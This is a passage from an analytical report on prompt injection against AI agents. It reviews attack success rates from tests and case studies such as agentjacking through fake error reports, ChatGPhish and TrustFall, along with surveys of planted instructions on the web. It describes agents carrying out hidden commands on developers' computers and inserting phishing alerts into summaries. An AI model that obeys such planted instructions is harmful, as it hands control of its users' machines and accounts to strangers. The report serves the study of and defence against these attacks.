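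Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's results, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Most likely, some situations resist nearly every attack, while in others attacks succeed repeatedly.

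Tests of Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat show a similar pattern. When the agent controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later tests of this kind, so the sample was probably small. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

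The browser results for Opus 5 are even more concentrated. Its 3.7% represents about 48 successful attempts, all in 11 environments. Attacks in those 11 worked more than 40% of the time on average, while attacks in the other 118 never worked. The 3.7% figure therefore understates the danger to people whose agents are in a vulnerable environment and overstates it for everyone else.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests, in which the attacker learns from each failure, are harsher than real life. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about an agent that a company has built for itself, but it is weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy and publish only the version that works. The victim's agent would then face a single attack that had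 already succeeded many times on the attacker's copy.

A planted page can also reach many agents at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction sent to a thousand inboxes, which puts at risk every susceptible agent that summarises one of them. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and the attack worked on 0.1% of them, about 100 people would have a hijacked agent, even though the risk to any one user would be small.

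### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic's September card reports an unexpected result from coding agents. The company's models have a filter for requests that could help computer criminals. When a request triggers the filter, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of the new one.

Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without the filters for planted instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios. However, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered only 369, and none of those attacks worked. With the filters on, the overall success rate fell to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

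The new model seems to have been more robust than the system people would use. A safeguard against helping attackers had sent most of the work to an older model that attackers could more easily divert. Anthropic says it is trying to improve how the filters work together. The effect was specific to this test, since the older model did no worse than the new one on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

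### Agentjacking

In June 2026, nine days before Microsoft published AutoJack, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described "agentjacking", a way to take over coding agents through false error reports. The attack used Sentry, an error-tracking service whose MCP server lets agents read a company's error reports. By design, anyone can send Sentry a report about a company's public website. Tenet showed that such a report could contain a disguised instruction, and that an agent asked to fix the error might carry it out on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions.

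According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests. The agents ran the planted command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 85%.

This is far higher than the rates in Anthropic's system cards. Tenet's tests came before Opus 5, which may be part of the reason, but the kind of instruction probably matters more. An instruction on a web page to send away private emails is unrelated to the user's request. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to find and apply a remedy, and Tenet's planted text looked like one, so the agent had little reason to notice that it had left its task.

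Accounts differ on how far the attack went outside the laboratory. Tenet says that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in "controlled testing", with confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, but that it breached nothing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* goes further, describing the testing as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies".

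CPO Magazine's wording is too strong for a security company's test code. Even so, these cases are better evidence than a demonstration on one workstation, because agents in use at companies ran a program that an outsider had chosen, and the companies' existing security did not prevent it.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because it could find their Sentry keys, which Sentry intends to be public. An organisation was at risk only if its developers also used an AI agent to read the error reports, so the number at risk was probably lower.

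Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to make a fundamental change, calling the problem "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one particular piece of text. The Next Web criticises the filter for treating only a symptom, which seems right, because an attacker can reword an instruction. But Sentry has a point too, because its service exists to collect whatever a failing website sends, and Tenet itself describes the underlying flaw as a limitation of the models that nobody can simply patch. Tenet released its own protective tool, Agent-JackStop.

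In Agentjacking, the planted text arrives through a trusted tool instead of a web page, and no browsing agent is involved. The result was still much like AutoJack's, since in both cases a stranger's program ran on a developer's computer.

### ChatGPhish

Permiso, another security company, showed that a web page could place a phishing message inside ChatGPT. Phishing tricks people into giving away passwords or other private information, usually with a message that appears to come from a company they trust. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, describes tests in which a user opened a page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a false security alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link chosen by the attacker.

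The alert looked like part of ChatGPT's answer, with nothing to show that it came from the page. In another version, it contained a QR code. Scanning the code with a phone would take the victim away from the protections on their computer, such as a password manager that won't fill in a password on a site it doesn't recognise. Permiso got the same results with a page on GitHub and with an ordinary web page of its own. It stresses that the fault is not in Firefox, which only passes the page's contents to ChatGPT.

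In most of these tests, the user still had to click or scan something before any harm followed. But ChatGPT automatically loaded images from an address the attacker chose, which revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the summary. This small leak could tell an attacker that a particular target had read the page. Permiso doesn't report how often the planted text worked, so its results can't be compared with the rates in system cards.

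Permiso sent OpenAI its first report on 29 April, and OpenAI replied a day later that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published three weeks later.

A duplicate label suggests that OpenAI knew of the problem, but it doesn't show what OpenAI planned to do. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded on 31 May that there appeared to be no fix, and there is no sign that OpenAI has announced one since. eWeek also wrote of a "campaign" by "threat actors", although Permiso had described only its own tests. eWeek's most cautious advice was not to have ChatGPT summarise web pages at all. A less drastic precaution is to treat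 links and QR codes in a summary as though they came from the page, which would have prevented most of the harm Permiso described.

BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, had a related flaw called WebPromptTrap. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in an ordinary-looking article could alter the agent's summary to lead the user to approve an authorisation request. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0. Agents commonly ask the user for permission as a defence, but this does little when the attacker has influenced what the user reads before deciding.

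### Demonstrations closer to AutoJack

Microsoft's researchers expected AutoJack's pattern to appear in other tools, and some demonstrations from the same spring share parts of it. The security company LayerX found that any extension in a user's browser, even one with no special permissions, could give commands to Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. Claude's extension trusted scripts because of where they were running and didn't check who had put them there, a mistake similar to trusting everything that comes from localhost. However, the attack required an extension on the victim's computer, so visiting a web page was not enough.

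In TrustFall, an attack that the security company Adversa AI described, a developer opened a stranger's code folder in a coding agent and confirmed that they trusted it. A setting in the folder then started an MCP server, and with it the attacker's program, before the agent did any work. As in AutoJack, the model made no decision that could have stopped the attack. The developer did see a prompt, but it asked about the folder and did not mention a program.

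These demonstrations support Microsoft's broader warning that software near an agent often trusts a request because of where it comes from. None of them repeats AutoJack's whole attack path, in which a page in an agent's browser reached another service on the same computer.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Security teams have also searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. In April 2026, Google published a survey based on Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used the Gemini model to judge the purpose of each result, and then checked the results by hand.

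Most results of the first search were harmless. Articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use. For example, a survey by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, quotes such commands and opens with a request that AI agents not follow them.

After filtering, Google found many pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted to influence summaries of their pages or have assistants recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and several contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work and thought most of the malicious pages were experiments or pranks by individuals. It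 did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many pages this involved, so it could be a modest increase in something very rare. The archive leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and a search for known phrases will miss unusual ones. Skilled attackers are more likely to avoid known phrases, so the survey is probably better at finding amateurs.

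A month earlier, Unit 42 had drawn a more alarming conclusion from websites its own security systems had detected. It wrote that planted instructions were "no longer merely theoretical" and that attackers were actively using them. Its most serious example was a page selling military-style glasses with a false discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 reported this in December 2025 as the first such case it had observed.

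Someone had put real effort into that page, because approval would have helped sell the product. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertisement checker in real use.

Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A spa wanted only positive reviews, a job seeker wanted to be called extremely qualified, and a blog included an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Of all the planted instructions Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 9.5% were meant to get past content checks.

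The 14.2% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed it, because it has little information about which instructions work. A line on a personal website telling an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the owner meant it as a joke and no agent obeyed it. Google examined similar commands and judged them less serious, which seems more plausible.

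Other companies found clearer signs of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten planted instructions that the security company Forcepoint found. Their aims included financial fraud and stealing access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's and Forcepoint's work and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

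The security company Zscaler documented two campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation to carry out a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them. An agent looking for documentation will often open one of the first results.

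### From planted text to actual harm

Neither Google nor Unit 42 reports a case in which an agent followed one of the instructions they found and caused damage. A survey of websites can show that someone has planted instructions for agents, but not whether an agent has followed them. Finding that out would usually require records of which pages the agent read and what it did next. The companies that run agents and their customers have those records, but a team searching web pages does not.

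The lack of confirmed harm might mean that most attempts fail, which fits the tests fairly well. Professional attackers who knew they would reach the agent failed in most attempts even against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and Google's survey suggests that most planted text is much cruder than their attacks. In real use, an agent also has to come across the page, which Anthropic's tests guaranteed.

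It might also mean that victims don't notice. Tenet argues that existing security tools miss agentjacking because every step looks like something the developer has authorised. Someone whose agent paid the wrong account might blame an agent error or their own instructions. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the first seems likely to account for more, at least for the period the surveys covered.

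Google's data stop in February 2026 and Unit 42 published in March, so both surveys predate AutoJack and neither covers the second half of the year. Google had earlier explained the low level of activity by saying that the attacks had seemed difficult and that a hijacked system often could not do much for the attacker. It expected attacks to grow in both number and quality, because agents were becoming more capable, and so more valuable targets, while criminals were using AI to lower their own costs.

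Much of the difference between the demonstrations also comes from what each agent could do. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser AI that can only summarise is "low-risk", and that the danger grows with the agent's privileges. In ChatGPhish, the assistant could mostly only show the user a false message. The coding agents in Tenet's tests could run programs, so a similar planted instruction gave an attacker access to a developer's passwords and code.

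Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose in autumn 2026, but this is not evidence that websites are hijacking other people's agents, because in those attacks the agent works for the attacker from the start. Unit 42 had built an example of such an agent in the spring, a test system called Zealot that could attack a cloud service with little human help.
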